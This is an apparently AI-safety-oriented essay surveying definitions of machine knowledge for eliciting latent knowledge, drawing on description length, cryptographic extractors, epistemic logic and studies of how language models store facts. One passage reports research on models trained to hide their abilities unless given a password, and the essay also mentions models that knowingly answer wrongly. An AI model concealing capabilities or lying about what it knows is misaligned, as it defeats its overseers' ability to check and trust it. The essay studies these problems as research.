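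The overseer can run this test without knowing whether the diamond is there, as long as they know that diamonds have weight. A state that tracks what all the instruments show would still pass, so the test has to include effects that the fake does not imitate. If no edit can separate two properties, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of them the state represents.

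## Knowledge measured by the cost of extracting it

To test whether a predictor uses the information it carries about the diamond, an investigator has to find the right internal state and edit it. A different approach treats the model as a resource and asks how much work it saves someone who wants the answer. On this proposal, a model knows the answers to some questions to the degree that the following difference is large:

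cost of correct answers without the model − cost of correct answers with the model

This makes knowledge a matter of degree, and nobody has to choose a class of permitted decoders in advance, as usable information requires.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, state an exact version. A task T consists of inputs, such as school math problems, and a rule for scoring answers. C(T_δ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on the task. C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that does so when it can also use a model with weights θ. The information the model contains about the task is

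I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

This resembles Thompson's K(x) − K(x|r), but with a target score in place of an exact output.

Suppose an overseer wants to know which of 1,000 vaults still hold their diamonds, and the answers are independent coin flips. Without a model, a program that outputs the answers has to contain them, so it is about 1,000 bits long. If the predictor has 1,024 units and one of them is d, a program can specify that unit in 10 bits and read it for every vault. If the fixed instructions take another 50 bits, the program is 60 bits long, so access to the model shortens it by about 940 bits. But if the overseer already has every starting state and plan, a very short program can compute S XOR K without the model, and access to the model saves almost nothing.

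If knowledge is measured by a cost difference, a model therefore gets credit only for what it adds to what people already have. That suits an overseer who wants help, but it is odd as a definition of knowledge. A model that can add 2 and 2 presumably knows the answer, even though it saves nobody any work.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied their measure to three open language models. Without adaptation, none got more than 29.6% right on a set of school math problems, but a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. They could not measure C(T_δ), because nobody knows the shortest program that solves such problems without a model. Their estimate of C(T_δ | θ) is only an upper bound, since a shorter program may exist. In place of C(T_δ), they used a randomly initialized network as a control. The best score they could reach with it was 1.1%, compared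 with 67.6% for the same network after pre-training, so the added programs were not solving the problems by themselves.

### Bits, examples and training steps

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had already applied a similar idea to probes. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have a model's activations for many words, but only Alice has the labels, such as each word's part of speech. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can send a trained probe and then correct its errors, which takes more bits if the probe is complicated. Or she can send the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. She never has to send the probe, but she needs more bits if it takes many examples to predict well.

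Sending eight yes-or-no labels uncompressed takes 8 bits. If a probe trained on the first two gives each later label a probability of 0.9, the remaining six take log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits each, and the total is about 2.9 bits.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison between real part-of-speech tags and tags assigned to words at random, with a probe that has two hidden layers. The lengths below are for the first way of sending the labels:

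| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags, so judging by accuracy alone, we would conclude that the network knows those tags better. Description length gives the opposite, more sensible result, because the probe for random tags has to be much larger. The block-by-block method led to the same conclusions.

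Counting the bits needed to specify the decoder also deals with the functionals that can rank any answer first. With 817 questions and four candidates each, listing the correct answers takes 2 bits per question, or 1,634 bits. A code that can specify a functional for each of the 4^817 possible lists also needs about 1,634 bits on average. Such a functional saves no bits over listing the answers, so it doesn't count towards what the model knows.

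Other researchers measure how much training it takes to extract knowledge. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), fine-tuning had apparently deleted a model's ability to handle stories with a twist, but the model relearned it from far fewer samples than a control model needed. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts the parameters trained. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

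These measures can give very different results. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that an update of 1 bit for each parameter of their smallest model would take about 3 × 10⁹ bits, while the whole fine-tuning dataset takes only 3 × 10⁷. Counting changes to the weights can therefore overstate how much information the training had to supply by a factor of 100. Program length can instead understate the difficulty of getting an answer, because it ignores running time, and a very short program may run for centuries. The number of examples needed depends on the training algorithm. Since none of these is the single correct measure, an investigator who claims that a model knows something in this sense has to say what they counted.

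### Proofs of knowledge in cryptography

Cryptographers have defined knowledge by extraction since the 1980s. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the proof of knowledge, an exchange in which a prover convinces a verifier that it knows something, such as the solution to a puzzle. They did not define it formally. Bellare and Goldreich judged later formal definitions inadequate and proposed their own in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (1992). Under their definition, a machine knows a solution if an efficient algorithm that can query the machine can output a solution. They call this algorithm the knowledge extractor.

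Their example uses two graphs, G₁ and G₂, which are the same graph with differently numbered points. The secret is the renumbering that turns one into the other, which may be hard to find if the graphs are large. The exchange has three steps:

1. The prover renumbers G₁ at random and sends the result, H.
2. The verifier picks 1 or 2 at random.
3. The prover shows how to renumber G₁ into H if the verifier picked 1, or G₂ into H if the verifier picked 2. The verifier accepts if the renumbering is correct.

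The verifier sees only one of the two renumberings, which does not reveal the secret. The extractor, unlike the verifier, can rewind the prover. It lets the prover send H, asks for the renumbering of G₁, restores the prover to its state just after it sent H, and asks for the renumbering of G₂. Applying the first renumbering and then reversing the second turns G₁ into G₂.

For instance, let G₁ have lines 1–2 and 2–3, let G₂ have lines 1–3 and 3–2, and let H have lines 1–2 and 1–3:

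| Point in G₁ | Same point in H (first answer) | Same point in G₂ (second answer, backwards) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |

The first and last columns give the secret. They turn the lines 1–2 and 2–3 of G₁ into 1–3 and 3–2, the lines of G₂.

A prover who doesn't know the secret can still succeed half the time. It guesses which number the verifier will pick and makes H by renumbering that graph. Bellare and Goldreich call this probability the knowledge error, κ. If the verifier accepts with a probability p greater than κ, the extractor must output the secret after an average number of steps of at most

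|x|^c / (p − κ)

where |x| is the length of the public input and c is a constant. (Goldreich, in *Strong Proofs of Knowledge*, later replaced the average with a strict time limit.)

The example shows where p − κ comes from. Let a be the probability that the prover can answer both questions about the H it sends. Otherwise it can answer at most one, so p is at most a + (1 − a)/2, and a is at least 2p − 1 = 2(p − 1/2). A prover that succeeds 90% of the time can answer both questions at least 80% of the time, so the extractor needs at most 1.25 attempts on average. If the prover succeeds only 51% of the time, the extractor may need an average of 50 attempts. Repeating the exchange reduces the error. After 20 rounds, a prover that guesses succeeds about once in a million times.

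Each query to the machine counts as one step, however long the machine takes to respond. Bellare and Goldreich conclude that a machine with no time limit may know facts that nobody could deduce even in double exponential time. Getting such a fact takes few steps with the machine and infeasibly many without it, so the difference in computation is large.

Much of this carries over to ELK. An investigator can rewind a language model exactly by saving its activations and continuing from them with different questions. The definition also requires one extractor that works for every prover, because an extractor built for a single prover and puzzle could contain the solution. But anyone can check a renumbering, whereas the vault's overseer can't check the statement that the diamond is gone. And the definition covers only knowledge that the prover demonstrates. If a prover refuses every question,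 p is 0 and the definition implies nothing about what it knows, although ELK is most concerned with this kind of model.

### Samples and computing budgets

A simple way to extract an answer from a language model is to ask many times. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) counts a model as having latent knowledge of a fact if at least one of 50 sampled answers is correct. The facts were identifiers in medical databases, such as the code for ataxia. At first, the 8-billion-parameter model's most probable answer was correct for only 22 of 800 medical terms. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi then fine-tuned the model on all 800.

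On average, the model needed 2.9 passes through the training data to learn facts of which it had latent knowledge, and 11.4 to learn the others. Facts for which more than a tenth of the original samples were correct took about one pass. This could be partly because well-known facts are easier to learn. But latent knowledge still raised the rate of learning by a factor of about 2.7 when Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi controlled for how often the terms and codes appeared in the medical literature. So besides describing the samples, the definition predicts how quickly the model learns a fact.

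This test works here because there are many possible answers. If each sample is correct with probability q, the chance of at least one success in 50 is 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰. The database has 18,961 entries, so a model that guessed uniformly among their codes would pass 0.26% of the time. With four options, a guesser would fail less than once in a million times. With two, it would almost never fail, so the test would count any model that sometimes says "yes" and sometimes "no" as knowing whether the diamond is there.

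Even with many options, a favourite answer can look like knowledge. If a model gave one common code 4% of the time whatever the question, it would pass the test for that code's own term 87% of the time. A better test would restore the missing half of the cost difference by comparing how often the model gives the code when asked about the right term with how often it gives the same code when asked about other terms.

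Program length handles guessing better, because specifying a single yes-or-no answer adds at most about 1 bit to a program, so no model can get much credit for it. But if a model answers all 1,000 two-option questions about the vaults wrongly, a program can get them all right by reversing the model's answers, which adds almost nothing to its length. The model then counts as knowing all 1,000 answers, which is the right result only if it is lying rather than sincerely mistaken.

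Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, set a budget of computing time instead of samples. A model's explicit knowledge is what it can reliably give as an answer to a well-chosen prompt. Its implicit knowledge is whatever any algorithm can work out, within a fixed computing budget, from the probabilities the model assigns to texts. One such algorithm compares how probable the model finds a statement s after two different openings:

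log P(s | "The following statement is true:") − log P(s | "The following statement is false:")

If the difference is positive, the algorithm answers "true".

Extracting knowledge can take far less computation with access to the model's probabilities. Someone who can only sample needs about 1/P attempts to see a text of probability P even once. For a text of 20 tokens that each have probability 1/2, that is about a million attempts, while an algorithm with access to the probabilities can compute P directly by running the model over the text. A model may also assign a higher probability to a correct solution than to a wrong one without being able to produce the correct one. But taken literally, this definition counts everything the algorithm could compute alone as the model's knowledge. For example, an algorithm can multiply two large numbers without using the model, so here too one has to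 subtract what the same amount of computation can achieve without the model.

### Eliciting or teaching

Fine-tuning complicates any measure of cost, because the correct answers may come from the training data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to distinguish eliciting an ability that the model already has from teaching it a new one. The two can look identical at the start, since a hidden ability and a missing one both produce wrong answers. They measure how much information the model absorbs from n training examples:

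EDL = (sum of the losses on each example before training on it) − n × (loss of the final model on new examples)

Here is how that might work for 100 yes-or-no examples:

| Case | Loss during training | Final loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability already present | 1 bit on the first two examples, then 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 bits |
| Ability learned gradually | falls steadily from 1 bit to 0.1 | 0.1 | 45 bits |
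| Random labels | 1 bit throughout | 1 | 0 bits |

The first two models end up equally good, but the second had to learn much more from the data. The third row shows why a low figure is evidence of elicitation only when it comes with a large improvement.

One example may be enough if the model only needs to be shown what to do. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could be correctly answered with "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a single example shows which kind of reply is wanted. The companion study *Bits That Count* found that a few bits in one example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance, while teaching takes orders of magnitude more information to reach a comparable level. Learning the required format can make unlocking and teaching harder to tell apart, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the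 output that contains the answer.

For separate facts, the best control is to test facts that were not in the training data, because nobody can learn the code for one medical term from the code for an unrelated one. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi fine-tuned the model on 400 terms from a gene database and tested it on 379 others that it had got wrong. Only 22 (5.8%) became correct at any point, and the model already had latent knowledge of most of them. Even this may overstate elicitation, because 24 of the 43 answers that were correct at the start became wrong at some point. When two answers are almost equally probable, a change in the weights can make either one the model's top answer.

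That control fails for skills, because a model that learns multiplication from examples will also get new products right. Skills instead require a comparison with a similar model that lacks the skill but receives the same training. Donoway and colleagues made such a comparison and report that teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand, in a different notation, reduced the information needed for the target task roughly 10- to 100-fold. This is good evidence that the measure responds to prior ability. Donoway and colleagues do not regard EDL as a measure of "knowledge" in a philosophical sense, because a model can also improve its predictions by exploiting superficial patterns.

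Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that one pre-trained model needed about 6 gigabytes of added program to reach its best score in mathematics. After its developers trained it further, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. The further training seems to have made existing knowledge reachable with a shorter program, but it included data for the same test, so it may also have taught the model something new.

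### Known but expensive to extract

If a developer trains a model to answer truthfully only after a random 128-bit password, someone who can only send prompts would need around 2¹²⁷ attempts to find the password, yet it would be strange to say that the model doesn't know the answers. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) trained models to show their abilities only when given a password, then tried to elicit those abilities without it. Fine-tuning worked best, examples in the prompt and prewritten openings worked fairly well, and steering the activations was ineffective. The cost of extraction therefore depends heavily on what the investigator may do to the model, and it may be high only because nobody has found an easier method.

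For ELK, the relevant measure is the complexity of the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even if the translator is arbitrarily complex. In a forum exchange about their report, a critic argued that this makes the problem intractable, since no practical method can produce a reporter that is too complex to compute. The reply was that the translator may be arbitrarily complex without being complex relative to the predictor. It might always need 0.1% as much computation as the predictor and still grow without limit as predictors grow. In that case, training both together need not be much harder than training the predictor alone.

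For example, if n yes-or-no facts describe the starting state and plan, the lookup-table predictor has 2ⁿ units, and a translator that adds up the units for "the diamond is there" has to read half of them. For n = 20 that is more than 500,000 units, but the translator is still smaller than the predictor.

Whether this holds in general depends on the definition of knowing. Suppose a model knows a fact only when the fact changes its behavior in a way that lowers its loss. The predictor then already makes the fact available to its later steps, and a translator could repeat that computation and put the result into human terms. The translator's complexity would be at most about the predictor's, plus an amount that depends only on the complexity of the human's picture of the world. This limit is a hope, and nobody in the exchange claimed to have proved it. It does not apply to information the predictor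 merely carries, such as an encrypted message it copies from layer to layer.

The critic also proposed a definition that counts both program length and time. A program reads a record of the predictor's computation and outputs two bits, one for whether it can tell if the fact holds and one for the answer. The predictor knows the fact in a given situation if there is such a program, always right when it claims to be able to tell, with

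K + log₂ T < L

where K is the program's length in bits, T its running time in steps and L a chosen limit. The program has to be right in every situation where it claims to be able to tell, because otherwise "always output yes" or "always output no" would do. As the critic noticed, a program can still cheat by recognizing a single situation and containing the answer for it.

Adding a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time causes a further difficulty. A 1,000-bit program that tries all 2¹²⁸ keys to an encrypted message has a total of only 1,128, although it would never finish in practice. A useful translator of 10,000 bits that takes 2³⁰ steps has a total of 10,030. Any limit on the total that allows the translator also allows the key search, so length and time need separate limits.

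A short, fast translator may still be hard to find. A program that contains the key is only slightly longer than one that searches for it, and it decrypts the message at once, but somebody has to find the key first. In ELK, the overseer needs correct answers to search for the translator, and these are available only for questions that people can judge.

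## Knowledge as truth in every situation compatible with a machine's state

A translator can be short and fast but still almost impossible to find, and one long-established definition of knowledge ignores that difficulty. It comes from the theory of distributed computing, in which separate computers coordinate by sending messages. Designers often reason about what each computer knows. For example, once the sender of a data packet receives an acknowledgement, it knows that the packet has arrived and can delete its copy. Halpern and Moses (1990) pointed out in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that formal proofs left this reasoning out, and they gave it an exact meaning.

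### Runs, points and local states

A run is a complete history of one way the whole system could behave. A system is a set R of runs, together with a rule that says which basic facts hold at each moment of each run. A run r and a time t make up a point, (r, t). At every point each agent i has a local state rᵢ(t), which contains the information available to it. The agent knows a fact φ if φ holds wherever the agent would be in the same local state:

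Kᵢφ holds at (r, t) if and only if φ holds at every point (r′, t′) in R with r′ᵢ(t′) = rᵢ(t)

An agent can be anything that has a state. In their textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) ascribe knowledge even to wires. Researchers still use the definition, for instance to reason about vehicles at a junction in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols* (2024).

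In the toy vault, the runs are the four combinations of D (the diamond is there) and T (the fake is up). Suppose a machine's whole local state is what the camera shows. If C = 1, three situations fit that state, and the diamond is there in only two of them, so the machine does not know D. If C = 0, only one situation fits, and the machine knows that the diamond is gone. A machine whose state is the pair (D, T) always knows whether the diamond is there. The table gives what each choice of local state knows about the diamond:

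| Local state | D=0, T=0 | D=1, T=0 | D=1, T=1 | D=0, T=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units d and t | gone | there | there | gone |
| Sum d + t | gone | – | there | – |
| Camera C | gone | – | – | – |
| The same in every run | – | – | – | – |

Under this definition, whatever an agent knows is true, because it must hold at every point compatible with the agent's local state, and the actual point is one of them. If an agent knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, then it knows ψ. It also knows what it knows and what it doesn't know, since both depend only on its local state. These are the main properties of a logic called S5.

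Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, acknowledge that philosophers reject S5 for human knowledge, partly because it describes perfect reasoners. They consider it harmless here because their notion of knowledge is external. A designer uses it to reason about a machine, and the machine cannot answer questions on the basis of such knowledge. Halpern and Moses likewise say that a processor needs no awareness and no computation to have it. Even an agent with only one possible state knows every fact that holds throughout the system. A brick in the toy vault therefore knows that an empty pedestal on the screen means there is no diamond. (It also knows every theorem of mathematics, an instance of logical omniscience.)

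The definition extends to groups. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact holds at every point where all the members have the same local states as they do now. In the vault where an arm can move the diamond, D = S XOR K. If we treat the units for S and K as two agents, neither knows D, but together they have distributed knowledge of it. When the next layer computes d, a single unit knows D. Halpern and Moses call this kind of step fact discovery, and the term describes quite well what a linear probe gains from the extra layer.

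### Machines with provable knowledge

In the 1980s, Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling used the same definition to build machines. *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) presented an approach called situated automata, in which knowledge is a relation between the state of the machine and the state of its environment over time. The usual view in artificial intelligence, as the paper described it, was that a machine knows a fact if its state encodes a sentence stating it, or if the machine can derive such a sentence from others it has stored. *The Synthesis Of Digital Machines With Provable Epistemic Properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) applied the situated automata approach to circuits, down to individual gates and delays.

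A later report, *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990), explains how to design such a machine. Suppose a memory location a has the value v. The information it carries, Mₐ(v), is the set of all points at which a has that value, and a carries the information that φ if φ holds at all of them. The designer first decides what each value is supposed to mean, then obtains the rule for updating the location in three steps:

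1. Combine what the old value implies with what the new input implies.
2. Work out what must then be true one clock tick later.
3. Choose a value whose intended meaning follows from that.

The stored value is correct at every tick if it starts out correct, the inputs mean what the designer assumed, and the description of the environment is right, because each update then preserves its correctness. The designer's software does all the logical reasoning in advance, so the finished circuit stores no sentences and performs each update within a fixed time.

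The overview *Rosenschein and Kaelbling* gives an example of Kaelbling's. The designer states that it is raining whenever a certain input bit is on, that rain makes the ground wet, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The designer wants an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet. With a second input that is on whenever the sun is out, the following circuit would do:

wet now = rain OR (wet before AND NOT sun)

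If the rain bit is on, the ground is wet because it is raining. If the output was on before and the sun has not come out, the ground was wet and still is. The output starts at 0, but this initial value is not meant to indicate whether the ground is wet.

This account of knowledge has a proof and doesn't require the machine to contain anything like a sentence. But the proof starts from a specification of what the values should mean and what the environment can do. Nobody writes such a specification for a neural network, so an investigator applying the definition has to choose the runs and the local state after training.

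### Which runs count

What an agent knows depends on which situations are possible as well as on its local state. *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* explains that a program can check whether x = 0 by looking at its own state, but that the result of a test for knowledge depends on which other runs are possible. For a trained model, candidates for the set of possible situations include those in the training data, those it meets in deployment, and all that are physically possible.

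Suppose the set of situations is the training data, which in the toy vault is the three rows other than the bottom one, where the diamond is missing and there is a fake. C = 1 then fits only two situations, and the diamond is there in both, so by this definition the camera image knows that the diamond is there. It no longer knows this once we add the bottom row. With a finite training set, the definition also attributes far too much knowledge to the model. If every text in the set leads to a different internal state, each state occurs in only one run, and the model knows everything true of that run, including facts unrelated to the text, such as what the person who typed it had for breakfast.

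Using the runs that occur in deployment is more sensible, but it makes what the predictor knows now depend on what happens later. If a fake will go up at some point, C = 1 doesn't count as knowledge of D now. It also makes knowledge depend on the rest of the system. Rosenschein and Kaelbling note that the more a designer constrains other components, the more information a signal carries. For example, if the search for plans never chose one that puts up a fake, C = 1 would count as knowledge that the diamond is there, even though the camera was unchanged. That is reasonable for a designer who controls the search. But in ELK, the overseer wants to know what the predictor knows because the search may find plans that nobody can vouch for.

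If we count every physically possible situation, almost nothing is known. Suppose a stray particle can set unit d to 1 when the diamond is gone. This might happen in only one run out of a trillion, but it means that the diamond is missing in some situation where d = 1. So a predictor with d = 1 never knows from that unit that the diamond is there, even in runs where the unit works perfectly.

Image recognition offers a more realistic example. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments by Feather and colleagues, who generated images whose activations at a chosen layer matched those for an ordinary image. When they matched a deep layer, the results resembled noise, and people sorting them into 16 classes did little better than chance. If such an image is a possible run and we treat the two sets of activations as the same state, the network cannot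 know that the ordinary image shows a diamond, because the noise image shows none. Training could reduce the problem. Networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images produced more recognizable matches, though a gap from human perception remained. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that images made to match several networks at once can look natural, so the noise may be due to the peculiarities of one network.

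The obvious remedy is to exclude bizarre runs, much as Dretske treats some conditions as fixed when deciding what a signal conveys. This would also let the definition account for mistakes, which it otherwise cannot do because everything known is true. If the remaining runs contain only predictors that read the plan correctly, d = 1 means that the diamond is there. When a predictor in an excluded run misreads the plan and computes d = 1, its state still means that the diamond is there, although it is not.

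This definition still requires someone to choose the set of runs. *A Theory of Machine Learning* (2024) objects that defining knowledge as truth in all epistemically possible worlds is circular, because those worlds are the ones compatible with what the agent knows. Halpern and Moses avoid the circularity by fixing the set of runs first, which works for a message protocol because its rules determine what can happen. But for a predictor trained on video, whether to include runs with a fake is a large part of what the definition was meant to settle.

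### Which numbers are the local state

Halpern and Moses also let an agent's view be its complete history, its present state, the contents of its memory or only its current position in the program. An agent whose view is its complete history never forgets what it has observed. After the toy predictor has output C = 1 and erased d and t, it would still know that the diamond is gone if its view is its complete history, but not if its view is its present state. Halpern and Moses see no single correct choice, because different applications need different views.

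*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) suggests, as a rule of thumb, including in an agent's state the information it may use when deciding what to do. In the toy predictor, this could mean d and t, since the last step uses both, or only their sum, since the forecast depends on nothing else. In the table's bottom row, the predictor knows that the diamond is gone if its state is d and t, but not if its state is only their sum. In a real network, the options include one unit, one layer, or all the activations stored for earlier words. Including the weights makes no difference if every run uses the same trained network, because the weights are then the same at every point.

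If we take the machine's state to be a standard language model's internal state at the last token, that state identifies the whole prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves this by treating the distance between two prompts' states as a smooth function of the weights. This function is not zero everywhere, so the weights at which it is zero form a set with zero volume. Random initial weights will not fall in that set, and ordinary training does not move them into it. In billions of comparisons on six models, no two prompts had the same state.

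If the state is the model's exact activations, then the model knows all and only the facts that its prompt settles. A network with random weights does too, so the definition has the same problem here as mutual information.

Rounding changes this, and the proof does not cover it. Suppose a state consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. Each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so possible prompts outnumber states once prompts are longer than about 4,200 tokens. At 5,000 tokens, an average of at least 2¹²⁵⁰⁰ prompts share each state. Almost all of them are gibberish, but unless the network groups prompts by what they imply about the diamond, some will contradict anything the original prompt settled. If every string of tokens counts as a possible run, rounding the activations may therefore take the model from knowing everything in its prompt to knowing almost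 none of it.

### Scrambled states still count

Even with well-chosen runs, the definition ignores how hard a state is to read. The pair (S, K) knows D although no linear probe can find it. The key does not have to be part of the state either. Suppose a machine stores only an encrypted message about whether the diamond is there, and the sender uses the same 128-bit key in every run. Each encrypted text then corresponds to only one message, so the machine knows the message's content, even if the machine contains no trace of the key and could not decrypt the message in a billion years.

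A language model's state can also determine an answer that is hard to compute. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that a model's last-layer states at every position determine a single input text, so the only difficulty is computing it efficiently. The injectivity paper's algorithm does this by trying candidate tokens one position at a time, but it requires the states at all positions. That paper leaves open the problem of finding an efficient method that uses only the final state, although by this definition a model in that state already knows the whole text.

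### Adding probabilities

A natural way to weaken the definition is to put probabilities on the runs and say that an agent nearly knows φ if

P(φ | local state) ≥ 1 − ε

for some small ε. The stray particle now does little harm, because it lowers the probability that the diamond is there, given d = 1, only slightly below 1. Whether the target of ELK should be such a credence or knowledge is a separate choice.

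This version also connects knowledge with action. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (2020) shows roughly that if an agent acts only when a fact is very likely to hold, then when it acts, it must usually be in a state that makes the fact very likely. Suppose an alarm depends only on the predictor's state, and the diamond is gone 99% of the times it goes off. Then for at least 90% of alarms, the state makes it at least 90% probable that the diamond is gone. The probabilities given the state must average 0.99 over all alarms, and if more than a tenth of them were below 0.9, the average would be less than 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.99.

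Under the strict definition, looking at more of a machine's state never removes knowledge. Rosenschein and Kaelbling relied on this property, which lets a designer build components separately and combine them. The weaker definition lacks it, because extra information can lower a probability. In the toy vault, C = 1 makes it 2/3 probable that the diamond is there, which is enough if the threshold is 0.6. If the state also includes unit t, and t = 1, the probability falls to 1/2, so the larger state does not nearly know that the diamond is there, although the smaller one does. Rosenschein and Michal Irani dealt with this by having the designer state bounds on probabilities that hold given only partial information about the machine's state.

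Using probabilities does not solve the problem of scrambled states, because if a state determines the prompt, then P(φ | state) equals P(φ | prompt) for a trained network, a random one, or one that has encrypted its input. Halpern and Moses recognized that a definition of knowledge meant to match what a processor can do often has to depend on the processor's computing power.

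## Consequences the model has never worked out

If a definition of knowledge ignores limits on computing power, anyone who knows that two primes have the product 8,633 also knows that they are 89 and 97, because no other primes have that product. Likewise, anyone who knows a 600-digit product of two primes would know the primes, even if nobody can factor it, and anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic would know every theorem. This problem, called logical omniscience, affects any definition of knowledge as truth in every situation compatible with a person's information. One such definition is in Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* describes as the foundational text of the field.

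In the vault with the arm, the diamond's final place D depends on both its starting place S and the arm's move K (D = S XOR K). Suppose the predictor only has to predict the footage from a camera that films the arm. That footage depends on K alone, so training does not reward combining S with K, although both are among the network's activations. If the overseer asks whether the diamond is on the pedestal, an honest reporter could compute the answer from S and K, or reply that the predictor has never computed it.

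### Repairs to the logic

Hintikka mentioned, without favouring it, a reading on which the formal operator stands for what follows from a person's knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Hector Levesque adopted this reading in 1984 for implicit belief, which covers everything that follows from what an agent explicitly believes. He gave explicit belief a weaker logic, in which an agent considers "situations" that may leave a statement undecided or make it both true and false. Suppose the agent explicitly believes "the arm moves" and "either the arm doesn't move or the diamond changes place". In a situation where "the arm moves" is both true and false, both beliefs are true even if the situation leaves undecided whether the diamond changes place. The agent can therefore hold both beliefs without explicitly believing that the diamond changes place.

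One problem is that the agent still counts as believing some consequences it has never worked out. Any situation that makes "the arm moves" true also makes "the arm moves or this 600-digit number is prime" true, so an agent that explicitly believes the first also explicitly believes the second, even if it has no concept of a prime. It is also odd to explain a computation the agent hasn't done by saying that it treats contradictory situations as possible.

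*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) extends Levesque's logic and adds a second logic, in which an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. An agent then explicitly knows a statement if it implicitly knows the statement and is aware of it. This requirement removes the unwanted belief about primes, but it doesn't help with factoring, since someone who is aware of 89, 97 and multiplication may still not know the factors of 8,633. We could let awareness be an arbitrary list of statements and leave the factorization off it, but then the list would only record which conclusions the agent has drawn, without explaining why.

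Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, found another fault in the definition of explicit knowledge. Suppose an agent is aware of the statement that the diamond is in the drawer, but not of anything about the arm. If the agent implicitly knows that the arm moves and that this puts the diamond in the drawer, it also implicitly knows that the diamond is in the drawer. The definition counts this as explicit knowledge because the agent is aware of the statement, even though the agent can only derive it from facts about the arm, which it is unaware of. Kubono and Tojo therefore make the situations an agent can tell apart depend on what it is aware of.

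A repair that deals with computation directly comes from Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*. They split an agent's local state into an algorithm A and data ℓ. Given a statement φ and the data, the algorithm answers "Yes", "No" or "?", where "No" means that the agent doesn't know φ and "?" means that it can't tell. The agent algorithmically knows φ if

A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes"

An expert and a novice at blackjack can have the same data but know different things, because they use different algorithms. An agent's state has to include the algorithm it uses because, for any single yes-or-no question, either "always answer Yes" or "always answer No" is right, and an agent that can run both does not necessarily know which to use.

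As stated, this definition allows error, so it describes belief more than knowledge. Halpern and colleagues call an algorithm sound if it answers "Yes" only when the agent implicitly knows φ and "No" only when it doesn't. If the algorithm is sound and never answers "?", algorithmic knowledge is the same as implicit knowledge again. If nothing constrains the algorithm, algorithmic knowledge has no interesting properties of its own. Applying the definition to a neural network is also hard, because a network isn't divided into algorithm and data. The predictor for the arm camera has no part that takes in a question about the diamond and answers it. The reporter does have such a part, but we still need to find out whether the reporter's algorithm counts as the predictor's.

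The philosopher Robert Stalnaker attributes the failure to limited access, since an agent may have information that is available for one purpose but not for another. Someone can check in a few seconds that 89 × 97 = 8,633 and still struggle to find the factors of 8,633. Fagin and Halpern's paper includes a related idea, in which one agent is like a society of minds that each have their own beliefs and don't always combine them. Soysal, in *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, combines access with algorithms. On this account, an agent knows φ if it can easily and correctly compute that φ is true, and so can make its actions depend on φ. The drawback is that "does the model know this?" has no answer until someone specifies the purpose and how easy the computation must be.

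### Facts that models store and fail to combine

Language models have this kind of access problem even with very simple inferences. A model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B, which Berglund and colleagues (2023) called the reversal curse. For example, a model trained only on "Russ is married to Hay" may be able to answer who Russ is married to but not who Hay is married to. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) cites evidence that the curse affects models trained on natural text as well as models that learned made-up facts.

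In their own experiments, they tested whether models combine two facts. They invented 693 two-fact chains, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned four language models on both facts of each chain, in separate documents and 30 wordings. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both directly and step by step. They held back the combined questions for the other 243 chains for testing.

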